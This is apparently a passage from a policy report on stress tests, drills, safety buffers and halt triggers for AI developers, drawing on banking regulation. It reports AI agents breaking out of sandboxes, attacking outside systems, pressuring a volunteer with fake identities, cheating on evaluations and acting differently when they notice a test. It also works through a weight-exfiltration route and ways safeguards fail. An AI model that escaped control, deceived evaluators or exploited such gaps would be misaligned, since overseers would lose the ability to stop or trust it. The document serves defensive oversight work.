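An earlier American test did much worse. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee home loans. Their dedicated regulator, OFHEO, spent almost a decade developing a stress test, which took effect in 2002. Prominent economists concluded that if the two companies met its standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". Both companies held more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008, the government took them over in a rescue that eventually cost $187.5 billion.

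Frame and colleagues studied the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which caused most of the losses. OFHEO had fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never revised it, even as lenders changed their standards. Defaults during the crisis were four to five times higher than the model predicted.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO copied the path of house prices from a slump in Texas and neighbouring states in the 1980s, with a fall of 11% from peak to trough. The actual fall was 18%. Prices in the scenario even rose for the first ten quarters, when new loans are at increasing risk of default. OFHEO also counted only the loans the companies already held on the day of the test, while the loans that contributed most to their failure dated from 2007 and 2008.

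Frame and colleagues then repeated the calculation with a model they updated every quarter, adding information such as borrowers' credit scores. This model would have revealed a capital shortfall about a year earlier than OFHEO's could. With the actual fall in house prices as the scenario, it would have revealed one at the end of 2006, almost two years before the takeover. The first result is more useful to a test designer because regulators could have updated the model without knowing the future. Frame and colleagues don't consider a test flawed just because events turned out worse than its scenario. A regulator could demand enough capital to survive anything, but the cost might outweigh the benefit.

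European regulators also passed banks that soon ran into trouble. In July 2010, they tested 91 banks and failed seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. A year later, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with a capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, when it needed only 5%. Three governments had to rescue it that October. The test measured Dexia's capital, but the bank's immediate problem was that it could no longer borrow the short-term money it depended on.

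An AI developer could repeat each of these mistakes. It could rely on a monitor's detection rate measured on an older model, choose a scenario in which the agent gives staff plenty of warning, or test its safeguards only against current models when a more capable one is due next quarter. It could also measure the wrong thing, as happened with Dexia, if it checks that a monitor raises an alert but not that anyone acts on it.

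### A procedure for AI

A developer can run the simplest kind of exercise, a tabletop, by having staff talk through a scenario in a meeting. In a drill, staff carry out their actual tasks, usually against a dummy target. Tabletops are cheap and reveal disagreements about who is in charge. Only a drill can show that the shutdown command works. The same procedure suits both:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Take some from past incidents and invent others.
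2. **Set the pass criteria.** Write down what has to happen, how quickly and who has to do it, before anyone knows the result.
3. **Run the exercise.** Use the staff, permissions and tools that would be available on an ordinary night.
4. **Record where it broke.** Note the time of every action, including those that worked only because someone was lucky.
5. **Repair the faults.** Give each repair an owner and a deadline.
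6. **Repeat.** Run the same scenario to check the repairs, then a different one to check that they weren't too narrow.

Changing one condition in a real event is a good way to invent a scenario. If a monitor blocked an agent's attack last month, staff could work through the same attack with that monitor switched off. The resulting scenarios are realistic, but they all resemble past events.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha suggests scenarios that depart further from recorded failures. In one, a model copies itself out of a developer's systems but then fails to improve itself, so nobody can tell how dangerous it is. In another, a cyberattack disrupts a research laboratory's biosafety procedures. Mengesha finds that current safety frameworks lack explicit triggers and response plans for such cases, partly because developers treat each type of hazard separately.

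Practices that US agencies published in October 2026 recommend drills and severity scoring as preparation, according to the National Law Review. Before restarting after an incident, a developer should confirm that its monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. It should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. The agencies add that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it, so at least one scenario should include such an attack.

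### Working back from an unacceptable outcome

Reverse stress testing starts with an outcome that the organisation could not accept and works back to what would have to fail, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a scenario and checks whether the organisation would survive it. British regulators introduced reverse stress testing for banks and insurers after the 2008 crisis, requiring each firm to identify what would make its business unviable.

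Suppose the unacceptable outcome is that a model runs on computers its developer doesn't control. An agent would have to gain access to the model's weights, send them out, finish before anyone stopped the transfer, and find a machine able to run them. The developer can then quantify each condition. If the weights take up one terabyte, sending them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, it takes about 22 hours. Staff who need two hours to respond could stop the transfer only if that limit were in place.

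The next step is to look for a single fault that removes several barriers at once. For example, one administrator's account might be able to read the weights, lift the traffic limit and silence the alarm, so an agent that stole its password could defeat all three safeguards. A reverse test is most likely to find something an ordinary test would miss when it looks for such faults, because people who choose a scenario in advance tend to let one thing go wrong at a time.

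A reverse test can also reveal that a barrier doesn't exist. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity quickly, although people often assume the authorities could do this as a last resort. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent events backup generators and batteries kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If a company refused to act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. A framework should not count cutting the power as a safeguard until someone has shown who could do it and how fast.

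The method still depends on people's ability to think of routes to the outcome. People running a reverse test could not have named the unknown flaw that let OpenAI's agents back onto the internet in July 2026, but they could have assumed that some unknown flaw would give agents a route out and asked what would stop the agents next.

### An agent reaches an outside system at night

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published timings from a real case in its *Incident Report* (2026). In July, AISI ran a hacking evaluation in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

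The agents acted between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged suspicious traffic. Staff began reviewing it within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation in real time, and has since decided to introduce one. Staff would have scored very well in a drill timed from the alert, although the agents may already have been active for up to three days. Exercises should therefore measure response time from the agent's first forbidden action.

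Suppose that an agent in a training run contacts an outside company's server at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. To set a time limit for staff to respond, the developer needs some idea of how fast an agent can do damage. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest takeover of a well-defended simulated company network took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If staff waited until 9 a.m. to respond, the agent would have had seven hours. Many real systems are easier to break into, so the developer sets a limit of 30 minutes.

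It runs the drill with a scripted agent and a dummy server, without warning the night staff. The results below are invented.

| Safeguard | What happened | Minutes since first contact | Who could stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network restrictions | An approved website forwarded the agent's traffic, so the connection went through. | 0 | The network gateway, by refusing the connection |
| Live monitor | It flagged the connection but had permission only to send an alert. | 4 | Nobody who knew about it |
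| On-call engineer | The engineer read the alert but needed approval to stop a training run. | 26 | Nobody yet |
| Research manager | The manager answered the third phone call and gave approval. | 121 | The engineer, on the manager's authority |
| Shutdown command | It ended the run but left the agent's stolen login working. | 130 | The run had stopped. |

The developer missed its limit by 100 minutes, and it spent 95 of the 130 minutes reaching the manager. Letting the on-call engineer stop any run without approval would cut the total to 35 minutes, still five over the limit. Letting the monitor pause the agent automatically would cut it to about four. If the monitor raised three false alarms a day and each caused a ten-minute pause, the developer would lose about 2% of its training time, which seems acceptable.

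The developer should repeat the drill with the automatic pause switched off, because a monitor that detects this scripted agent may miss a real one, leaving only the engineer to stop it.

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes the "stand-down drill" in the last row of the table. The drill checks that an agent told to stop can no longer use any system and is no longer doing anything. It has to involve agents working as a team, since one agent may have passed its task or its passwords to another. The October practices also call for pausing similar agents and cancelling every login the agent used. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that had to pause testing after its "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, although it gives no details.

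If the agent escapes during a training run and earns a high reward for it, resuming from the latest saved version could reinforce the behaviour, and punishing it carelessly could teach the model to hide the behaviour. The practices recommend planning a recovery that avoids both outcomes, and the drill should include choosing how to recover.

### Exercises so far

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two AI tabletop exercises in 2024. More than 50 AI experts attended the first, on 13 June, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). They spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system and discussed how to share information about it. In the second, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for working together on such incidents. CISA (2025) released the final playbook, which includes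 voluntary procedures for sharing information, in January 2025.

The playbook is the main product of the two exercises. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims, which included examining companies' response procedures, but doesn't describe where those procedures failed. Lucas, in *Thoughts*, praised how CISA ran the first exercise but thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve, and suggested asking what specific information each party lacks. A better criterion might be whether a cloud provider could tell a developer within an hour which customer's agent was attacking a hospital.

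AI developers hold exercises too, but disclose little about them. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and said it did not treat them as inevitable. Much of the planning concerned how to educate Congress afterwards, which may be useful but doesn't test whether anyone could stop the agents.

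AISI has done more to test models and technical safeguards. One of its teams attacks AI companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses in them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, completed simulated attacks on software outside its assigned scope 29.2% of the time. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

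AISI also built Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into. Its computers ran automatic protection, but it had no security team and no AI responding to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. Nobody has published a test in which a frontier model attacks a defended network while real staff try to stop it.

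### Scenarios that repeat the last failure

Test designers tend to copy the most recent disaster. OFHEO based its stress test on a regional slump from the 1980s. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 kept short-term interest rates near zero, as they had been after the 2008 crisis. Rates instead rose above 4% that year, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but that scenario would not have revealed its main weakness.

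After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI designed a test of whether models exceed their assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Both were tested without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra did worse than Sol. The tests differed in many ways, so the contrast doesn't reveal which difference mattered. It does show that a perfect score on a test based on one incident is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a different kind of attack.

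The usual remedy is to add scenarios that nobody has experienced, including some from reverse stress tests. The Federal Reserve moved towards this in 2024 by adding scenarios that included rising interest rates and more expensive deposits, though the results did not affect banks' capital requirements. There is little evidence yet that invented scenarios predict real failures. AISI found past incidents valuable for designing tests, but called detecting entirely new failures "an urgent and open technical question". A developer should therefore keep the old scenarios and judge the invented ones by whether they uncover faults worth repairing.

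### When the tested party learns the test

A published test is easier to prepare for than an actual emergency. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted fitting cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. AI models may do something similar without anyone intending it. AISI found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, breaking the rules to reach the answer. It reads transcripts by hand to keep cheating out of its published results, but it can exclude only the cases it recognises. It also named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its out-of-scope test, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing that the environment was artificial.

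Staff also learn to predict tests. If drills always take place on a weekday morning, the night shift never practises and everyone else knows when to be alert.

One remedy is to keep the details secret and change them often. The Bank of England's CBEST programme has done this since 2014, using hired testers who attack the live systems of financial firms while only a small group inside each firm knows beforehand. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and governments file their planned responses to shared scenarios. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, and drills and real incidents would prompt updates. Nobody has tried the registry for AI. Many participants could have access to its scenarios, so a regulator using them for drills would need to keep some variations secret.

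If a test is kept secret, the tested party can't spot and challenge mistakes in it. But publication can discourage updates. The law required OFHEO to publish its whole model, and Frame and colleagues suggest that the resulting paperwork may be one reason OFHEO never revised it. In 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its own models for comment, while one of its governors, Michael Barr, warned that banks would game them. For AI, a sensible compromise would be to publish the pass criteria and the general types of scenario, but keep the date, the target and the agent's route secret until the exercise is over.

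### What a pass is worth

One successful drill provides very little statistical evidence. If staff stop the agent in a single surprise drill, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is 95%, using the same calculation that produces the rule of three. After 12 successes in 12 independent drills, the bound is still 22%. Drills are useful mainly for finding faults, so a drill that finds none is usually less useful than one that staff failed.

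People usually treat a pass as proof of reliability, as the claim about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shows. To discourage this mistake, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. But a warning in a technical document may not change how managers use the result.

When safeguards pass a test, it would help to also publish the point at which they break. In the night-time example, managers would read that staff stopped the agent within 30 minutes, which sounds reassuring, and also that the response fails if the monitor misses the first connection. They would then know what they are still depending on.

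A passed drill should also count only for a limited time. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. A company that assumed its network was safe because it had resisted Sol would have been wrong within one generation of models. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget. AI developers have even less reason to wait for a set date, because they usually know when a more capable model is about to start training and can repeat the drill before then.

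## Setting safety buffers

A passed drill or a low score on a capability test shows how a safeguard or a model performed on one day. A developer that waits until a test shows real danger will act too late if the test was slightly wrong or the next model improved faster than expected. A buffer is the margin the developer keeps between the present state and the point of danger to cover such errors.

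Four things can use up that margin. A test may understate what a model can do, because a few testers working for a week will miss tricks that millions of users find. The model or its successor may improve before the next test. Staff need time to notice trouble and respond, and in 2026 noticing alone sometimes took months. And some failures are unforeseen, as when an unknown software flaw let OpenAI's agents back onto the internet in July.

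A developer can keep its margin in several forms:

| Margin | What the developer does | What it mainly absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Strengthens safeguards while models are still well below the dangerous level | Measurement error and growth between tests |
| Time | Makes sure staff can respond much faster than harm can develop | Delay |
| Access | Gives a model fewer tools, users or connections than the safeguards could probably handle | Delay and unknown failures |
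| Independent safeguards | Keeps more of them working than it strictly needs | Unknown failures |

The first version of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) suggested a time buffer, with a newly discovered weakness fixed within half the time it could realistically take for catastrophic harm to occur. Limiting access can also give more time to respond, as the cap on outgoing traffic did in the earlier example of a stolen model.

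Nuclear plants limit how long a reactor can run without a spare safeguard. An American plant that loses one of its emergency generators typically has 72 hours to repair it before operators must start shutting down the reactor, even if the other generator works. An AI developer could set a similar limit for training runs. A run that needs two working safeguards would start with three, and staff would have a fixed time to restore a failed one before the run stopped.

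These margins are poor substitutes for one another. A wide margin in capability is no help with an alert that nobody reads.

### How large a capability margin has to be

Suppose a developer can measure a dangerous ability on a single scale. The score at which it has to act is:

action level = dangerous level / (understatement × 2<sup>months between tests / doubling time</sup>)

The doubling time of AI models' time horizon is disputed. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it can complete at a set success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a doubling time of roughly four months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR, which devised the measure, found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about seven months over 2019 to 2025. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so measurements of the latest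 models can't settle the question.

If ability doubles every four months and tests are six months apart, ability can grow by a factor of 2<sup>6/4</sup>, or 2.8, between tests. If testing also understates ability by a factor of 1.5, true ability could reach 4.2 times the measured score by the next test. The developer then has to act when a model scores about 24% of the dangerous level. A model that scored 23% could actually be at 35%, and its successor could reach 98% by the next test.

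| Assumptions | Act at this share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| Base case (four-month doubling, six-month interval, 1.5-fold understatement) | 24% |
| Ability doubles every three months | 17% |
| Ability doubles every seven months | 37% |
| Tests take place every three months | 40% |
| Testing understates ability threefold | 12% |
| Staff need two more months to put safeguards in place | 17% |

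The last row is the easiest to forget. The base case assumes that the safeguards are ready on the day of the test.

Testing more often could reduce the buffer, but hurried tests may be less accurate. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic had found that the shorter interval forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. In the example above, moving from six months to three would not reduce the buffer if the rushed tests understated ability by a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.5.

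Anthropic once had a sizing rule of this kind. Its 2023 policy measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer. Growth between tests could use up a factor of four, which left a factor of 1.5 for training to continue during testing.

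Under the policy, when a model reached the warning level, Anthropic would switch on the next level's protections if they were ready, and otherwise pause training and analyse the risk. If the test turned out to be too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one. If the model had already passed the real threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

A fixed margin in capability lasts for less time as progress speeds up. Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with effective compute that grows 81-fold a year instead of ninefold. At those rates, a sixfold buffer would last under five months instead of almost ten. A developer that expects faster progress therefore has to widen its margin or test more often to keep the same warning time.

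### When capability has no single scale

The formula treats ability as one number, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps in a row, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the attack in 11% of attempts. If its success rate per step rises by less than a fifth, to 95%, it completes the attack in 60% of attempts, more than five times as often.

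A model may also lack just one necessary capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a particular route. A model with nine of ten necessary capabilities may be nearly harmless until a new tool supplies the tenth, so the share it has doesn't usefully measure how close it is to being dangerous.

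A safety margin based on success rate would have given no warning of the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's defended network, because Sol's success rate was zero. Designers can reduce this problem by scoring partial progress, setting a separate margin for each route to harm, and treating a route as close to dangerous when only one ingredient is missing, though they still have to guess which routes exist.

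### Safety factors and bank buffers

Engineers build in margins that nobody is supposed to use. A safety factor is the load a structure can bear divided by the highest load it should meet in service. The usual requirement for aircraft structures is 1.5, which is low because aircraft need to be light, and workable because engineers know the loads well and inspect the parts often. Lift ropes wear with use and weigh little compared with what they protect, so their safety factors are usually between about 8 and 12.

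Bank regulators, by contrast, want banks to use their buffers in bad years. Under the international Basel rules, a bank must have core capital equal to at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. It keeps a further 2.5% as a capital conservation buffer. National authorities can add a countercyclical buffer, normally of up to 2.5%, when lending is growing dangerously fast.

| | Aircraft safety factor | Capital conservation buffer | Countercyclical buffer |
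|---|---|---|---|
| How regulators size it | From uncertainty about loads and strength, and long experience | Mainly from losses in past banking crises | From how far lending has risen above its long-run trend |
| When it may be drawn down | Never on purpose | When the bank makes losses | When the national authority releases it |
| What follows | Engineers inspect an overloaded aircraft and may have to repair it. | The bank has to limit dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. | Banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The authority rebuilds the buffer later. |

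The limits on a bank's payouts tighten as its conservation buffer shrinks. With core capital at 6%, for example, a bank has used 40% of the buffer and must retain at least 60% of its earnings. In the United States, annual stress tests help set the size of this buffer for large banks.

People may not use a buffer even when they are allowed to. During the pandemic in 2020, regulators encouraged banks to draw on their buffers, but the Basel Committee later found signs that banks had been reluctant. Releasing the countercyclical buffer avoids some of this reluctance because the authority lowers the requirement itself. The Bank of England cut its countercyclical buffer rate from 1% to zero in March 2020.

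AI developers need both sorts of margin. A capability margin should work like a safety factor, so that entering it always triggers a review. Spare monitoring capacity is more like bank capital, because staff will need to use it in a busy week. Suppose reviewers normally handle 100 alerts a day and could handle 150. The developer could decide in advance to stop launching new agents at 125 and pause the running ones at 150, so that nobody has to argue for a halt during an emergency.

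An AI safety buffer should widen immediately and narrow slowly, the reverse of the countercyclical buffer in banking. Authorities usually announce an increase in the banking buffer up to a year ahead, because sudden demands for capital could choke off lending, but a cut takes effect at once. If AI progress speeds up, a year's notice before widening the buffer would defeat its purpose.

### Margins in current frameworks

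Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must specify their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. They must also allow a safety margin. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, says this margin should reflect gaps in the evaluations and the risk that someone could circumvent the safeguards. The Code doesn't prescribe the margin's size. Since each developer chooses both its risk limit and the margin below it, a developer with a wide margin could still accept more risk than one with a narrow margin if its limit is laxer.

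Google DeepMind comes closest to the reasoning in the worked example. It sets "alert thresholds" designed to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may test more often or adjust the thresholds if the pace of progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". In April 2026, it added lower "tracked" levels for some risks to capture significant dangers that appear earlier.

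But the framework gives no number for the buffer. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level. If the model still seems far from that level and the risk seems acceptable, Google DeepMind may update the threshold as part of its response. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but a developer could also do it to remove an inconvenient warning. An outside body could check the reason for each change. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment and its limited external accountability.

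OpenAI builds in caution by acting when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, rather than waiting for confirmation. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level 25 days later. In the meantime, it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

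This approach handles measurement error well, because a doubtful result counts against the model. It protects less well against rapid growth. By the time the doubt arose, Astra already existed and may have passed the threshold.

Anthropic had a similar rule before 2026. It dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 and instead required its staff to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they couldn't show this, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and upgrade its safeguards. If it could not provide adequate protection, even temporarily, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause training any model that was at least as capable until the required security was ready.

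Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations call for "a strong argument" that risks are contained, and no longer list the exact protections for each future level. Anthropic does not commit to meeting them on its own. According to GovAI, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment but did not lower any safeguard already in place.

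### Cost and arbitrary size

In the base case above, the buffer makes the developer strengthen its safeguards six months before they become necessary if the assumptions are right, and more than eight months early if the tests were accurate all along. If the stronger safeguards needed 20% extra computing, as OpenAI's new monitoring did, running them eight months early would add about as much computing as seven weeks of normal work. Customers would also be worse off if stricter filters refused legitimate requests from biologists or security researchers.

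However, acting early usually means adding protection, which costs much less than stopping work. A developer can also prepare for a pause. In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training. A company without such a reserve may be unable to afford a pause when its framework calls for one.

Any particular buffer size is harder to defend. When Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, it said the science of evaluations was too immature for it to predict the precise margin it needed. Other proposals differ widely. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* tentatively suggested setting one threshold two orders of magnitude below the next, measured by the risk a model would pose without safeguards. If the higher threshold were a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, the lower one would be one in a million. This hundredfold margin in risk isn't directly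 comparable to Anthropic's sixfold margin in effective compute, and nobody has shown that either is right.

Engineers set safety factors before they were certain of the right values, starting with cautious figures and revising them as materials and inspection improved. In 1999, for example, the main American code for pressure vessels reduced its margin on material strength from 4 to 3.5. AI developers could do something similar by publishing the assumptions behind each buffer and comparing them with the next round of results. If a developer had allowed for 2.8-fold growth in ability between tests and found fourfold growth, it would know which assumption to change. Outsiders can tell whether a buffer has shrunk only if the developer publishes it as a number.

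### Competition and the pause pledge

A buffer is also hard to keep when rivals don't have one. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another developer had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind considers the extra risk from releasing its own model likely to be low if comparable public models have few safeguards.

The reasoning is sound for a single release, since a second dangerous model may add little to the harm from the first. But if developers follow it as a general practice, the least careful one sets the margin for everyone. Anthropic warned about this in the first version of its policy, in a footnote on how to measure a model's risk. It wrote that dangerous models elsewhere did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, and that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

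Anthropic now argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It still commits to delaying development in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that meet its threshold for automated AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

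The two commitments reverse the burden of proof. Under the old policy, uncertainty about a model led to stronger safeguards, and to a pause if those weren't ready. Now Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Critics also object to how the change was made. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was a binding promise. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The 2023 text partly supports both sides. It allowed the board to approve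 changes, but its example of when Anthropic might substantially loosen the rules was "a situation of extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a rogue state.

Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the retreat by several developers a "moving goalpost", and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse it. The loss of trust matters because a promise to pause can reassure competitors only if they expect the company to keep it.

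Anthropic later delayed training for six weeks, which shows that a company can still pause without a pledge. But the pledge was meant for situations where a rival was about to overtake the company, and the delay is not evidence that it would pause then.

Banking regulators faced a similar problem with the countercyclical buffer. If only a country's own banks had to hold it, foreign banks could undercut them. The Basel rules therefore require foreign banks to hold the same buffer against their lending in that country. No comparable rule binds AI developers, although Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether each developer's safety case is adequate.

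Until such a system exists, a developer could keep pausing as its default and drop that commitment only after an independent body confirmed that a rival had passed the same level without comparable safeguards. That body would need access that many companies might refuse, especially across borders. But Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so its original pledge would still have been in force under a clause like this.

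## Deciding when a few failures should change the rules

A safety buffer gives a developer time to react to a failure, but someone still has to decide whether the failure is serious enough to act on. A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires a review, a tighter limit or a halt after a stated number or kind of events. In the policies that METR surveyed, developers commit to halting if their safeguards are insufficient to manage the risk. But people can argue for weeks about what counts as insufficient, and those who know most about a failure often work on the project that a halt would delay.

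### Why the number has to come first

Most failures have an explanation, often a true one, that makes them look like exceptions. The Claude models that broke into three organisations' systems had an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. OpenAI had switched off its hacking classifiers before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Each explanation covers one event, but none explains why so many happened within a few months. A rule that forces a halt after three events in a quarter would apply even if staff could explain each one.

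Reviewers can also undermine a working monitor by dismissing its warnings one at a time. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

An episode at OpenAI in September 2026 shows what can happen when staff are unsure whether to stop a run. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox. A monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had announced that it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't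 conclusively dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

A fixed trigger can also force a halt over something unforeseen that turns out to be trivial. Allowing overrides makes sense if someone outside the project decides each one, gives written reasons, and publishes the number of overrides each year.

### A worked trigger

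Suppose a framework tolerates 0.5 serious events a quarter, or one every six months on average. If events occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of reaching each count:

| True rate per quarter | Two or more events | Three or more events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (tolerated) | 9% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 26% | 8% |
| 2 | 59% | 32% |
| 4 | 91% | 76% |

Two events in a quarter justify a review but not a halt, because that happens by chance in about one of every 11 quarters. Three justify a halt, because that happens by chance in only one of every 70.

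However, the halt rule is slow to catch a real problem. If the true rate has risen to 2 events per quarter, four times the tolerated level, the developer will still see fewer than three events in 68% of quarters. It will take about three quarters on average to reach the trigger, and about six serious events will have happened by then.

Whether to halt at two events instead of three depends on how much harm a false alarm does. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). If a false halt lasts that long, halting at two events wastes an average of one day a quarter, compared with about four hours for halting at three. But it also reduces the share of bad quarters that the developer misses from 68% to 41%. That looks worthwhile unless halts have other serious drawbacks, such as staff starting to treat them as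 routine.

Missed events make the rule even slower. If the developer detects 60% of serious events, a true rate of 2 a quarter produces an average of 1.2 recorded events, and the chance of missing the problem rises to 88%. The developer could bring that chance back down to 66% by halting at two recorded events, with a false alarm in about 4% of quarters.

Counting over a longer period gives a better trade-off between false alarms and missed increases. A developer that halts after six events in a year will halt by chance in 1.7% of years and will miss a fourfold increase 19% of the time. Applying the quarterly halt rule four times a year misses the same increase about as often (21%) but gives more than three times as many false alarms. However, the annual count can take a year to reach the trigger, and the developer may have replaced the model by then, so the count is useful as a backstop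 to the quarterly rule.

The framework also has to define what counts as one event. If one faulty setting lets 20 agents submit forms to government websites, counting each form would cause a halt, while counting the fault would not even prompt a review. Counting faults better fits the assumption that events are independent, but a single fault should still be able to force a halt if it affects hundreds of agents.

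### When one event should be enough

If the tolerated rate is low enough, a single event is strong evidence that something has changed. Suppose a framework tolerates an agent copying its own weights to an outside computer at most once in 25 years, or 0.01 times a quarter. The chance of one such event in a quarter would be 1%, lower than the chance of three events in the example above, so the first one should cause a halt.

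One event is also enough if it disproves a claim that the developer relies on. OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline, so an agent that reaches the internet has done something the set-up was supposed to prevent, even if it only visits a weather site. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that OpenAI automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

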